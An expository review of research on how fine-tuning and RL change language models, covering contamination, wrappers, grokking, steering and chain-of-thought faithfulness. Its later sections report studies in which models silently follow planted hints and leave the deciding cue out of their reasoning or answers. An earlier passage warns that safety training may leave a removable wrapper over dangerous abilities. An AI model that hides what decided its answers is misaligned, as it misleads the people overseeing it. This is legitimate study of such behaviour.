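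Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that random rewards may simply have made the Qwen model better at recalling answers from its training data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and gave the right answer to 53.6% without seeing the rest. Llama 3.1 completed 3.8% and answered 2.4% correctly. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, the Qwen model completed none. Its training data had evidently contained much of MATH-500, which researchers call contamination.

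To check, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems that nobody could have memorised. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved performance on them, but random rewards did not. Shao and colleagues found a similar pattern. On the 2025 AIME, which is more recent than the model, the rewards that didn't depend on correct answers changed its score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) traced the gains on contaminated problems to parts of the Qwen model that retrieve stored answers. But they also saw a small gain on LiveMathBench that memory can't explain, and the same questions improved whether the rewards were correct, wrong or random. They suggest the model had learned to set out its solutions better or to use abilities it already had.

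Other results are also hard to explain by contamination alone. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reports that uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) objects that researchers have found contamination only in the test problems, not in those used for training. This objection isn't very strong, since the scores come from the test problems.

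The best evidence that something besides memory is involved comes from *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026). The study used newly generated school mathematics problems and two versions of the model OLMo-2, which its developers had published from different points in its training. One version was from the end of general pretraining, and the other was from slightly later, after the developers had switched to a smaller selection of text with more material on particular tasks. The researchers then trained both versions on the same responses with the same random rewards.

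The later version gained 4.5 or 13.7 points on average, depending on which version had written the responses, while the earlier one gained 0.6 or 2.9. Since the responses and rewards were the same, the difference must come from what each version had already learned. In the best run, the later version went from 13.5% to 80%, but most runs gained far less, and nobody can pick out the best run without knowing the right answers.

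Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, one run in 32 rose from 20.5% to 68.5% on real problems. Without the instruction, no run got above 23%. A model can't learn to solve problems from random tokens, so this is strong evidence that the training elicited an ability the model already had, though it did so unreliably.

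*Checking the Checkers* (2026), which reviews the debate, considers the cause still open because the studies used different models, prompts and training settings. Contamination probably accounts for much of the gain on MATH-500, and existing ability for most of the rest. Under either explanation, a higher score after RL doesn't by itself show that the rewards taught the model any mathematics. Correct rewards may well have taught it some, since they helped more than random ones on problems the model couldn't have seen.

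### How much far transfer remains

Developers often report that RL on mathematics also improves a model's answers in other subjects, which would be far transfer. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, tested four small models on multiple-choice questions from other subjects before and after RL on mathematics. The average gain was 22.5 percentage points when measured with the kind of programs researchers use to find the answer in a model's response.

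About 82% of this gain, which had looked like far transfer, came from a change in how the models formatted their answers. Before RL, a model typically wrote "The correct answer is B". Afterwards it was more likely to put the B in a box, as mathematics problems require, and several of the scoring programs looked for a box first or accepted nothing else. When Lyu rescored the same responses with a program that accepted either form, the gain shrank to 4.0 points.

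These weren't the figures the models' developers had published, and for a larger, 32-billion-parameter model almost none of the gain came from format. So the result doesn't prove that far transfer is always small. It does show that a model can learn to box its answers during mathematics training and carry that habit into every other subject, which is a kind of far transfer, though an unintended one.

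SFT may transfer even less well than RL. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun et al., 2025) compared the two on Qwen3 models by testing five skills separately, including calculating, listing every possible case and finding mistakes. RL kept the models fairly balanced across the skills in both mathematics and physics, while SFT often made them much better at one or two skills but worse than the original model at others. Neither method helped much with tasks such as writing an article. SFT and RL changed a similar share of the models' weights, so the number of weights changed doesn't explain why SFT narrowed the models' skills more.

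## What fine-tuning changes inside the model

The number of weights that training changes is a poor guide to what a model has learned, so researchers look for the parts of the network that produce an answer and compare them before and after training.

They rely mostly on probing, ablation and pruning. Probes, which Dalton used to look for carries, read a fact, such as a running count, from the model's internal activity. Ablation switches off a component, usually by setting its output to zero, to see which answers get worse. Pruning removes weights or neurons (the network's individual units), usually after ranking them by how much they affect a task. A probe can show that information is present, while ablation and pruning can show that a part affects the answer.

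### A model that counts the wrong letter

Suppose a model can count how often the letter a appears in a string. A developer fine-tunes it to count b instead, but every training example happens to have exactly three more b's than a's. The model could learn to count b, or it could keep counting a and add 3, which gives the right answer on every training example. With the second method, it would answer 8 for a string with five a's and two b's, when the correct answer is 2.

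Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) ran experiments of this kind in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* and introduced the idea of a wrapper, a small learned transformation on top of an old computation that makes it look like a new one. In this example, the model still counts a, and the wrapper adds 3.

Jain and colleagues needed a definition of capability that doesn't depend on the model's final answer before they could say that the old ability is still there. They divide each input into a part that identifies the task, such as "count a", and the data to work on. A model has a capability if, for every input of that kind, a simple weighted sum of the activity in some layer gives the correct result. A model that answers 8 can still have the capability to count a, as long as the correct count, 5, can be read from one of its layers in this way. The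 definition applies only to a stated range of inputs, just as an 8-bit adder can add only numbers that fit in 8 bits.

Jain and colleagues call a capability the model already has strongly relevant to a new task if a small transformation of it would solve the whole task, and weakly relevant if that would work only on the training examples. In their example, a model has to continue a film review in a way that is consistent with the reviewer's opinion. Recognising whether the reviewer liked the film is strongly relevant. Spotting words like "not" is weakly relevant, because such words are common in bad reviews but also appear in phrases like "definitely not bad".

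The researchers used two kinds of small transformer. They built the first by translating a counting program directly into weights, so they knew exactly how it worked. They trained the second to count letters in artificial strings, then fine-tuned it on datasets in which none, half, 80% or all of the examples had one more b than a. They also varied how much they trained it to count b before fine-tuning.

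When only one in 1,000 of the earlier counting examples involved b, the fine-tuned model usually did well only on test strings with the same coincidence. With more earlier practice on b, it learned to count b properly, as long as some of the fine-tuning examples lacked the coincidence. The wrapper appeared when the model had little practice with b beforehand and every fine-tuning example fit the shortcut.

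### How the old ability came back

Jain and colleagues fine-tuned models at a low learning rate, which keeps each change to the weights small, then pruned just 5 to 15 neurons from models that had learned the shortcut. After pruning, the models could count a's again and got worse at the new task. A probe could still read the number of a's from the models' internal activity, and its accuracy varied across layers in much the same way as before fine-tuning.

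The researchers then retrained the models to count the letter a. Models with a lot of earlier training on counting b recovered within 100 to 1,000 training steps. Models with a wrapper took about 3,000 steps, compared with 4,500 for a model that was first trained to count b and had to learn to count a. That is a fairly small reduction for the models that are supposed to have the wrapper, so pruning and probing are better evidence that the old computation had survived.

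Fine-tuning does not always produce a wrapper. In the model built from a program, attention stayed on the a's after most kinds of fine-tuning, but it changed when the researchers used a higher learning rate and examples without the coincidence. As in DataAlchemy, how narrow the result was depended heavily on the training data.

Inside the model, a patch would look roughly like a wrapper, because it changes the tested answers but not the computation beneath them. This could mislead a developer, who would see perfect scores no matter how many more strings with three extra b's they tested.

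The same possibility is more worrying in safety training, where developers fine-tune a model to refuse dangerous requests. If that training adds only a wrapper, the model still has the dangerous ability, and Jain and colleagues warn that fine-tuning it for an unrelated job could accidentally remove the wrapper.

A harmless version of the test used models that write short children's stories. The models first learned to include features such as plot twists, and were then fine-tuned to leave twists out. With one of the most effective methods, only 12% of the stories still had a twist. When the model was retrained to write twists, that rose to 56% after 30 steps and 69% after 300. A comparison model that had never seen a twist in its original training also started at 12%, but reached only 31% after 30 steps and 44% after 300.

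Almost all of these percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, so each probably comes from just 16 stories. But the fine-tuned models also became better at predicting the text of stories with twists, and the comparison models never matched them on that measure. The ability to write twists had evidently survived the training meant to remove it.

### Shortcuts that are easier to read after training

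In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, published two years before the wrapper paper, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) found something similar in BERT, an older language model. They studied models that decide whether one sentence follows from another. Such models often predict that it does when the second sentence repeats a run of words from the first. This shortcut works surprisingly often, but it fails for "The nurse behind the singer laughed" and "The singer laughed".

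Researchers have developed several ways to train models not to rely on this shortcut. Typically, they train a weak model that picks up the shortcut, then focus the main model's training on the examples the weak model gets wrong. One of these methods raised accuracy from 6.5% to 57.6% on sentence pairs designed to defeat the shortcut.

Mendelson and Belinkov then trained a probe to tell, from the model's internal activity, whether the second sentence was a run of words from the first. The probe was right 91.3% of the time before the extra training and 95.1% after it. They also measured how far the internal activity could compress the labels marking which pairs had this property, and found a factor of 3.2 before the extra training and 4.7 after it. The models that relied least on the shortcut had internal activity that showed most clearly where it applied.

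*Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) found the same tendency in a range of methods. Only its own method made shortcuts harder to read, so this kind of training doesn't have to produce the effect.

The models may still have used the shortcut but learned to override it, which would be a wrapper. Alternatively, they may have learned to handle repeated words carefully, which also requires detecting them. An experienced exam candidate similarly spots a trick question sooner than a beginner does, without being more likely to fall for it. Probing can't separate these explanations, but the experiment shows that a model can stop making a mistake while still encoding the cue that caused it.

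### A network that replaced its method

Training can also replace one method with another. In grokking, the best-understood case, a network first memorises its training examples and then, after much more training on them, suddenly starts getting new ones right.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, which means that counting returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums. It soon got all of its training sums right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

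The researchers worked out how the trained network adds. It turns each number into a rotation and combines the two rotations. To choose an answer, it gives every candidate c a score based on

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where a and b are the numbers to add and k is a whole number that sets how far each step turns the dial. The score is 1, its highest possible value, when c is the right answer.

With only one value of k, some wrong answer always scores nearly as well as the right one. With k = 14, for example, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, since 14 × 8 = 112 and 112/113 is almost a full turn. The network therefore uses five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores. If all five count equally, the right answer gets 5 and the answer that is 8 too high gets 1.4.

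Ablation confirmed this account. When Nanda and colleagues removed the parts of the activity that correspond to the five values of k, the network did no better than chance. When they removed everything that corresponds to other values, it did slightly better than before. This is strong evidence because the researchers could predict which parts the network needed.

They also tracked how the network's method changed during training by measuring its performance with only the five values and its performance without them. At first, the network memorised sums. The rotation method then developed gradually alongside the memorised sums, while accuracy on new sums stayed low. Finally, weight decay (part of the training that keeps pushing weights towards zero) removed the memorised sums, and accuracy on new sums jumped only after that.

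Shortly before the jump, this network's poor scores would have led a tester to conclude that it had only memorised, although most of the general method was already in place. Poor scores also hid a change of mechanism in Shintani's hundreds column.

Grokking shows what training can do, but it is a poor guide to how most fixes work. Nanda and colleagues trained a tiny network from scratch for thousands of passes over its training data, and it grokked only with weight decay or another form of regularization. A developer who fine-tunes a finished model typically makes much smaller updates and stops much sooner.

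Even on this one task, networks don't always use the same method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which networks trained with different settings learned qualitatively different methods of modular addition. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how a network comes to use particular values of k through a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which favorable starting weights come to dominate the others.

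### Steering a base model with a few directions

Nobody has taken a reasoning model apart as completely as Nanda and colleagues took apart their small network. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried the reverse approach and asked how little they had to add to a base model to make it perform like a reasoning model. They worked in four steps:

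1. They collected about 430,000 sentences from each reasoning model's solutions and grouped them by the internal activity that accompanied them. This gave between 5 and 15 categories per model, such as breaking a problem into parts or carrying out a calculation.
2. They ran further solutions by the reasoning model through its base model and marked each token where the base model would have written something else.
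3. For each category, they learned one direction in the base model's internal activity. Adding activity in that direction pushes the base model towards what the reasoning model wrote at the marked tokens.
4. They had the base model solve new problems while the reasoning model ran alongside it. Wherever the two disagreed about the next token, the reasoning model's activity determined the category, and the researchers steered the base model in the matching direction.

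The hybrid's score is the share of the gap between the base model and the reasoning model that it closed. If the base model solves 60% of a set of problems, the reasoning model 90% and the hybrid 81%, the hybrid has closed 21 of the 30 percentage points, or 70% of the gap.

For four models trained with RL, the hybrids recovered about 76% of the gap on average across three sets of mathematics problems. For four models trained with SFT on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, the average was 11% on two of the sets and about 8.5% on all three. The fairest comparison is between three reasoning models that share the same 32-billion-parameter base model. These are their results on GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, and on the harder MATH-500:

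| Training of the reasoning model | GSM8K: base, hybrid, reasoning model | Gap recovered on GSM8K | Gap recovered on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL | 69.5%, 95.5%, 97.2% | 94% | 60% |
| SFT on another model's solutions | 69.4%, 78.4%, 97.6% | 32% | 15% |
| SFT, then RL | 69.7%, 77.9%, 97.9% | 29% | 14% |

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mostly teaches a model when to use operations it can already perform, and their RL results support this quite well. A handful of fixed directions can't contain the answers to hundreds of problems, and the researchers steered only about 5 to 12% of the tokens in the hybrids built from RL models. When they replaced the learned directions with random ones, the hybrids did worse than the unaided base models. When they kept the directions but picked the category at random, recovery fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28%.

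However, the hybrid gets valuable help from the reasoning model, which processes every line and identifies where a better solver would have written something different, even without specifying the replacement text. The base model also received only the question, while the reasoning models were told to reason step by step. Giving the base model a similar instruction might have closed some of the gap. On MATH-500, the two largest RL hybrids recovered only 50% and 60% of the gap, so RL may have taught the reasoning models something new.

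### Whether SFT installs new mechanisms

Venhoff and colleagues also conclude that SFT on another model's solutions installs new mechanisms. A model trained to imitate a teacher may have to copy operations that it couldn't perform before, whereas RL works with the model's own attempts. The three 32-billion-parameter models started from the same base and reached almost the same scores, so their training must explain why the hybrids differ so much.

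But a low score shows only that this method couldn't rebuild the improvement. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their directions may have failed to capture what SFT changed, and some of their figures support this explanation. With the 14-billion-parameter SFT model, about 82% of the steering on MATH-500 went into restating the problem, 17% into remarks about the model's own thinking, and almost none into calculation.

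This would make sense if the two models differed mainly in writing style. A model that imitates DeepSeek-R1 picks up its phrasing, and getting a base model to restate questions the same way wouldn't make it better at mathematics. A model trained with RL on its own attempts probably stays closer to its original style, so a few directions can account for more of the difference. Consistent with this, the SFT hybrids needed steering at more tokens, between 12% and 24%.

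Recovery for the SFT models was close to zero with the two smallest base models but between 12% and 32% with the two largest, which supports Venhoff and colleagues' view. They suggest that larger base models can already do more of what the teacher does. Recovery on MATH-500 didn't rise with size among the RL models, which counts against the alternative explanation that larger models are just easier to steer.

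The 76% is fairly good evidence that RL drew on abilities these models already had, but the 11% is weak evidence that SFT created new ones. Researchers could test the SFT claim more directly by rewriting the teacher's solutions in the base model's own style before using them for SFT. A sharp rise in recovery would show that style had been the obstacle.

### Attention heads that appear during training

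Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) drew a similar contrast between SFT and RL in *Thinking Sparks!* by looking at attention heads. They searched for the heads involved in answering mathematics problems both before and after training, and counted those found only afterwards.

Training a small Qwen model with SFT produced many new attention heads. About half of them appeared within the first 100 steps, and most remained until the end. With RL, only a few appeared at a time. These came and went during training, and their number rose and fell with the model's success rate. However, RL also produced many new heads in a Llama model, so the difference between SFT and RL may depend on what the model could do before training.

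New heads in a circuit could do new work, or they could be incidental. To find out, Park and colleagues took two models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's solutions and switched off about 5 to 10 heads at a time. These are the resulting scores on the 2024 AIME and on problems from the AMC, an easier American competition:

| Heads switched off | 1.5B model, AIME | 1.5B model, AMC | 7B model, AIME | 7B model, AMC |
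|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 66.2 | 40.0 | 81.9 |
| New "reasoning heads" | 26.6 | 59.0 | 53.3 | 78.3 |
| Heads found only in the base model's circuits | 30.0 | 53.0 | 53.3 | 83.1 |
| Heads found in circuits for trivia questions | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 79.5 |

The smaller model did slightly worse without its reasoning heads, as Park and colleagues expected. But the larger model's AIME score rose from 40.0 to 53.3 without its own, which is surprising if those heads do the reasoning. Park and colleagues suggest that some new heads aren't important for reasoning, or that they confuse the model.

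Chance may explain the rise better. The AIME has only 30 problems, so the rise amounts to solving 16 of them instead of 12. Switching off either of the other two groups raised the score by about as much, so there is no reason to think the reasoning heads in particular were lowering it. The drop in the smaller model amounts to a single AIME problem. The larger model evidently scores well without any one of these small groups of heads, so the experiment also doesn't show what the new heads do.

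Park and colleagues found a larger effect in models they had trained with SFT themselves. Switching off about ten of the new heads often brought scores close to zero, so the heads mattered. But switching off the trivia heads did the same to the smaller DeepSeek model, which suggests that removing ten heads from a small model can break it even if they have nothing to do with reasoning.

Another doubt is that some of the heads Park and colleagues found may only choose between two styles of writing. Their method compares a typical opening from the trained model, such as "Okay, so I have this problem", with one from the base model, such as "To determine", and picks out the heads that contribute most to the difference. Such heads could still improve the answers by starting a long chain of thought, much as the feature whose activation He and colleagues increased did, but they would trigger the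 reasoning rather than carry it out.

Park and colleagues also compared Qwen3-8B with its thinking mode on and off, using the same weights. Turning it on raised the model's AIME score from 30 to 80, but they found no heads that were active only in thinking mode, and the circuits in the two modes largely overlapped. A very large improvement can therefore come from using the same components over a longer chain of thought.

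### Old circuits that work better

An earlier study, *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), found that fine-tuning added hardly any new mechanisms. It examined how models keep track of things in a text, such as which of several boxes contains the key. Models fine-tuned on mathematics do this much better than the original models, although their fine-tuning didn't include problems about boxes.

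Fine-tuning helped mainly by improving a circuit the original model already had. In both the original and the fine-tuned models, this circuit found the answer by tracking the position of the right item, but the fine-tuned models handled that positional information better. When the researchers ran the original model's circuit by itself inside a fine-tuned model, it did better than the whole original model.

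The model with a wrapper that adds 3 reuses a computation that is wrong for its new task, while the model that tracks boxes reuses the right one. Jain and colleagues would call the old ability weakly relevant in the first case and strongly relevant in the second. Finding that a fixed model still uses its old circuit therefore doesn't show that the fix was a patch.

Park and colleagues suggest that their results differ because they trained only on mathematics and used models that write out long reasoning. That may be right, but the search method could also be a reason, since a search for differences between two writing styles would tend to find new components that a search for the parts that track boxes would miss.

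If fine-tuning often works by strengthening existing circuits, developers could try to strengthen them deliberately. Prakash, Ren and colleagues did this for school mathematics in *Constructive Circuit Amplification* (2025). They first collected a right and a wrong solution to the same problem from the same model, and looked for the token where the error began. To find it, they gave the model more and more of the wrong solution until it could no longer reach the right answer.

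Prakash and colleagues searched for attention heads and neurons that, when their output was doubled, made the model favour a next word that led to the right answer over one that led to a wrong answer. They then trained only those components. In one problem, 38 of 67 pupils are girls, and some of the girls are absent. After the model wrote that 6 girls were absent, "but", continuing with "the" led to the right answer and "no" led to a wrong one.

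Training as little as 1.59% of the model's components raised accuracy on the changed-number problems from *GSM-Symbolic* by up to 11.4%, with little effect on the model's other abilities. Such a small, specific change seems unlikely to have taught the model arithmetic, especially since the method works only on problems that the model already solves some of the time. The result shows that strengthening a few components can make a model more reliable on familiar kinds of problem, but not whether the gain would carry over to unfamiliar ones, because the training and test problems were variants of the same 100 originals.

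### Where a fine-tuned behaviour starts

Fine-tuning can change how a model reads a prompt, how it writes the answer, or both. Loos and Eberle (2026) separated these effects in *KV-Cache Patching*. As a language model reads, it stores numbers for each token and uses them when it writes later tokens. Loos and Eberle had a fine-tuned model read the prompt, then had the original model write the answer using the fine-tuned model's stored numbers. They also ran the experiment with the two models' roles swapped.

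The experiment covered 12 behaviours in three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Habits such as always answering in German, or refusing every request, mostly transferred to the original model when it used the fine-tuned model's stored numbers. The fine-tuned model usually lost these habits when it had to use the original model's stored numbers. Abilities such as analysing a sentence into a formal structure mostly didn't transfer, and depended on the fine-tuned weights being used while the model wrote.

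For the habits, much of the effect came from a few tokens that were the same in every training example, such as those in the system prompt and the markers around the user's message. Fine-tuning had, in effect, added an invisible instruction to the prompt. The original model could already write German, so it only needed a signal to do so.

This helps identify fixes that only trigger an ability the model already has. If a training fix for the car wash problem passed to the original model in the same way, the original model must already have been able to work out the answer. If the fix didn't pass, that wouldn't show the original model lacked the ability, because the changed weights may have added a new ability or strengthened an old one. Loos and Eberle also found that models relied less on the stored numbers after training with higher learning rates, or after training that adjusted all of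 the weights. Learning rate also affected whether Jain and colleagues' models kept attending to the wrong letter.

### Tasks that the model couldn't do before

Fine-tuning can strengthen a circuit only if the model already has it. *Beyond Static Interpretability* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) points out that studying a model before fine-tuning can't reveal which parts will perform a task that is entirely new to it. The paper reports that for new tasks, the neurons that seemed important before SFT differed drastically from those that mattered afterwards. Training only the neurons that looked important at the start could therefore prevent the model from learning the task.

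Chen and colleagues try to predict the important neurons by training the model very lightly on 1% of the examples and extrapolating from the small changes. In models of up to 30 billion parameters, these predictions guided later training better than neurons chosen from the original model did. This is good evidence that SFT doesn't always just amplify what was already there. But the same method can run on different neurons, as a program can run on different computers, so a change in which neurons are important doesn't prove that the model reasons in a new way.

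Within a single model, the amount of change can also depend on the task. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) studied ordinary language models that developers had retrained to fill in hidden tokens in any order. It listed the 1,000 most influential connections for each task before and after this retraining. When a Qwen model had to work out which person in a short story received something, about 320 connections were on both lists. For the number puzzle Countdown, only about 16 were on both, and the most influential parts had moved to much earlier layers.

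Kong and colleagues explain this by the demands of the tasks. A model can solve the story by reading from left to right, so the old pathways still work, whereas planning the whole calculation at once helps in Countdown. The retrained Qwen model also solved 48% of the Countdown problems, up from 24%. The overlap figures don't always follow this division, since about 370 connections stayed the same on another task that required looking ahead. But the move to earlier layers appeared on both tasks that required looking ahead, and in both model families. Changing the order in which a model writes is much more drastic than an ordinary fix, so we would expect it to cause larger changes inside the model.

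### Where the studies agree

When a model already had an ability that helped with the new task, training nearly always reused some of it. Park and colleagues emphasise what is new, but even in their circuits, about two-thirds of the original attention heads remained active after training on another model's solutions. The evidence for a new mechanism is strongest when training is very long, as in grokking, or when the model couldn't do the task at all beforehand. Developers often teach smaller models to reason through SFT on worked solutions, and it is still unclear how much of the resulting mechanism is new.

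Sceptics and supporters of elicitation both expected fine-tuning to reuse existing computation, so deciding between them requires knowing what the reused computation does. If it counts the wrong letter, the sceptics are right about that fix, and the model will fail once that count no longer happens to match the correct answer. An improvement that comes from tracking the right box more accurately should carry over to texts not used in training.

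The models in these studies are almost certainly much smaller than leading commercial models. Nanda and colleagues' network had one layer, and the largest model that Venhoff and colleagues steered had 32 billion parameters. Outside researchers can't prune or steer the leading commercial models because the companies that make them keep the weights private.

A larger base model probably has more abilities for training to reuse, as Venhoff and colleagues' results for SFT suggest. But the companies that build the leading models can train them with RL for much longer than most academic researchers can afford, which gives new methods more time to form. For now, only those companies can check whether training has reused existing abilities or formed new methods in their own models.

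## How to tell a changed mechanism from a patched output

A model's explanation isn't enough to show that a fix changed how it reaches its answers. A model trained on worked examples learns to write explanations like the ones in the examples, whether or not its answers depend on them. A patch could therefore get a model that used to answer "walk" to explain that the car has to be at the car wash.

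### Reasoning copied from the wrong maze

*Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), from Kambhampati's group, tested how much the content of written steps matters. The group trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. Each path in the training data came after a record of how a standard search program had explored the maze, cell by cell. The program follows exact rules, so a checker can verify every line of the records a model writes, which nobody can do with a chatbot's prose.

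The researchers then shuffled the records, so that each maze came with the record of a search through a different maze. The path at the end was still the right one. These are the results for models trained on 500,000 winding mazes without loops:

| Text before each path in training | New mazes of the same kind | Cave-like mazes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Correct record | 79.9% | 0.0% |
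| Record from a different maze | 83.3% | 11.7% |

The model trained on shuffled records never wrote a record that passed the checker, but it found slightly more paths than the model trained on correct ones. The gap was wider when the models were trained on one type of cave-like maze, at 89.1% with shuffled records against 56.2% with correct ones. Accuracy dipped only when the training data mixed correct and shuffled records, so the researchers suggest that consistency matters more than meaning.

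A valid record was also poor evidence that a model had learned to search. When the model trained on correct records found a path through a familiar kind of maze, its record passed the checker 97.7% of the time. But such a model solved only five of 100 grids that had open space around the start and the goal and should have been trivial.

RL raised the accuracy of the model trained on correct records of cave-like mazes from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of valid records fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. That drop is less surprising given that RL rewarded only the final path.

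The records evidently helped, since models trained without them found few paths. They may have given the model more room to compute or, as Valmeekam and colleagues suggest, acted as an addition to the prompt that makes a right answer more likely. The experiments show that written steps can improve a model's answers without describing how it found them, though the group doesn't claim that such steps never mean anything. Most of the models were tiny and were trained only on mazes, but fine-tuning an existing Qwen model with 8 billion parameters gave largely similar results.

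### Dots in place of reasoning

The text doesn't even need to contain words. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) gave a small model a list of numbers and asked whether any three have digits that add up to a multiple of 10 in every position. For 01, 10, 73 and 27, the answer is yes, because the first digits of 10, 73 and 27 add up to 10, and so do the second digits. The model learned to get every problem right with a row of dots before its answer, but without the dots it did badly on longer lists, even after five times as much training.

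The model learned to use the dots only because some of its training examples included the sum of every pair, and it could compute these sums in parallel. Examples in which each step depended on the previous one didn't teach it to use the dots. Chatbots of that period, such as Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did no better with dots than without them.

Newer models do gain from filler tokens. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that adding meaningless text such as "1 2 3" before the answer raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51% on mathematics problems it had to answer immediately. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found a much larger gain in DeepSeek V3, from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations.

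Unlike a written step, a dot is the same token whatever the model has worked out so far, so it can't pass a result back to the first layer for the next step. Pfau and colleagues explain that dots let a transformer do more calculations in parallel, but not long chains of dependent steps, such as tracking the order of five cups.

### Whether models disclose what decided their answers

A chain of thought can also make sense and still leave out the deciding factor. To test this, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains that left it out were longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain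 the omissions.

Young (2026) ran this kind of test on 12 openly available models in *Lie to Me*. They acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) shows that such figures depend on the classifier, the procedure that decides whether a chain of thought counts as acknowledging the hint. Figures from different studies are therefore hard to compare, so these rates may not indicate progress.

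Which text someone reads also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) looked at 10,506 cases in which the same 12 models gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its chain of thought but not in the answer shown to the user. This figure ranged from 19.6% to 94.7% across models.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that leaving out a hint doesn't by itself make a chain of thought unfaithful, because nobody should expect a step-by-step account to include a model's whole computation. This is a fair point about the word "unfaithful", but it doesn't help someone judge a fix. If a model can leave out the cue that decided its answer, a chain of thought that never mentions the distance to the car wash doesn't show that the model has stopped relying on distance.

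### When the text has to carry the computation

The best defence of written reasoning is that hard problems differ from hints like "the answer is B", which a model can use without any work. The model may be unable to solve a hard problem without writing down the steps, and then the text has to contain at least part of the computation.

In 2026, Dhoot compared the two situations in 11 models from six families. Some hints gave the wrong answer outright, while others encoded it in a calculation with the positions of letters in the alphabet. The models silently followed the simple hints much more often than they chose the same wrong answer without a hint. With the encoded hints, they chose the wrong answer about as often as they did without a hint, and when they did use one, they worked it out in the text. Dhoot points out that the models may have ignored the harder hints because they couldn't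 decode them, so the result isn't evidence that they are inclined to be open.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured when a model settles on its answer. They cut off chains of thought by DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B at various points and tried to predict the final answer in three ways: with a probe, by making the model answer at once, and by having another model read the text so far. On fairly easy questions that mostly test recall, the first two methods often predicted the answer correctly from the start, long before the other model could, while the model being tested kept writing as if it were still deciding.

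On graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. The researchers measured the mismatch by comparing how quickly the probe and the reader improved, with 0 meaning the same pace. For DeepSeek-R1, the mismatch was 0.417 on the easy questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, with 0.435 on the easy questions and 0.227 on the hard ones.

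These results only partly support the defence. They show that on hard questions the answer takes shape while the model writes, but they don't show that each sentence describes what the model is computing. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, recommends treating a chain of thought as a scratchpad the model uses rather than a story about its reasoning. Someone's scratchpad can show that they multiplied 12 by 7 without showing why they thought that would help.

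The range of problems that require written steps is also shrinking. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could, without written steps, solve math problems that take people 3.5 minutes with 50% reliability, and that the length of problem models could solve this way had been doubling every nine months. People answer the car wash question in seconds, so a repaired model might well compute the answer "drive" before it writes anything. A reader could then learn very little about the repair from the model's explanation.

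### A test procedure

Better evidence comes from changing something and checking whether the answers change as each account predicts. Suppose a developer has trained a model on errands like the car wash and wants to know whether it now works out what has to be at the destination. A reasonable test would go like this:

1. Before testing, write down what accuracy to expect from a changed mechanism and from a patch.
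2. Write new questions after finishing the fix.
3. Include matched pairs on which the old pattern gives a wrong answer.
4. Remove the fix, or bury it among other instructions, and test again.
5. Retest questions that the model got right before the fix.
6. If the weights are available, change the model's internal states and see whether the answers follow.

The prediction has to come before the test because people can explain almost any score afterwards. Sceptics and defenders can both cite a score of 70%, either as too low for reasoning or as too high for a patch. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, avoided this problem when they tested how edits to a prompt affect a model's behaviour. They counted an edit as having an effect if it changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the change was 15 points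 or less. They excluded results in between from their evaluation.

The test needs new questions because the developer may have written the training examples with the old ones in mind, or people may have discussed the old ones online. The new questions should also differ in more than their wording. A model that has learned the right answer about car washes may still fail when the question is about replacing a windscreen or taking a dog to the vet.

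The windscreen errand can also provide a matched pair. Someone who needs a new windscreen has to drive to the garage, but someone who only wants to pay last week's windscreen bill can walk. A model that had only learned to say "drive" would get the second question wrong, just as models gave memorised answers to the riddles with the trick removed.

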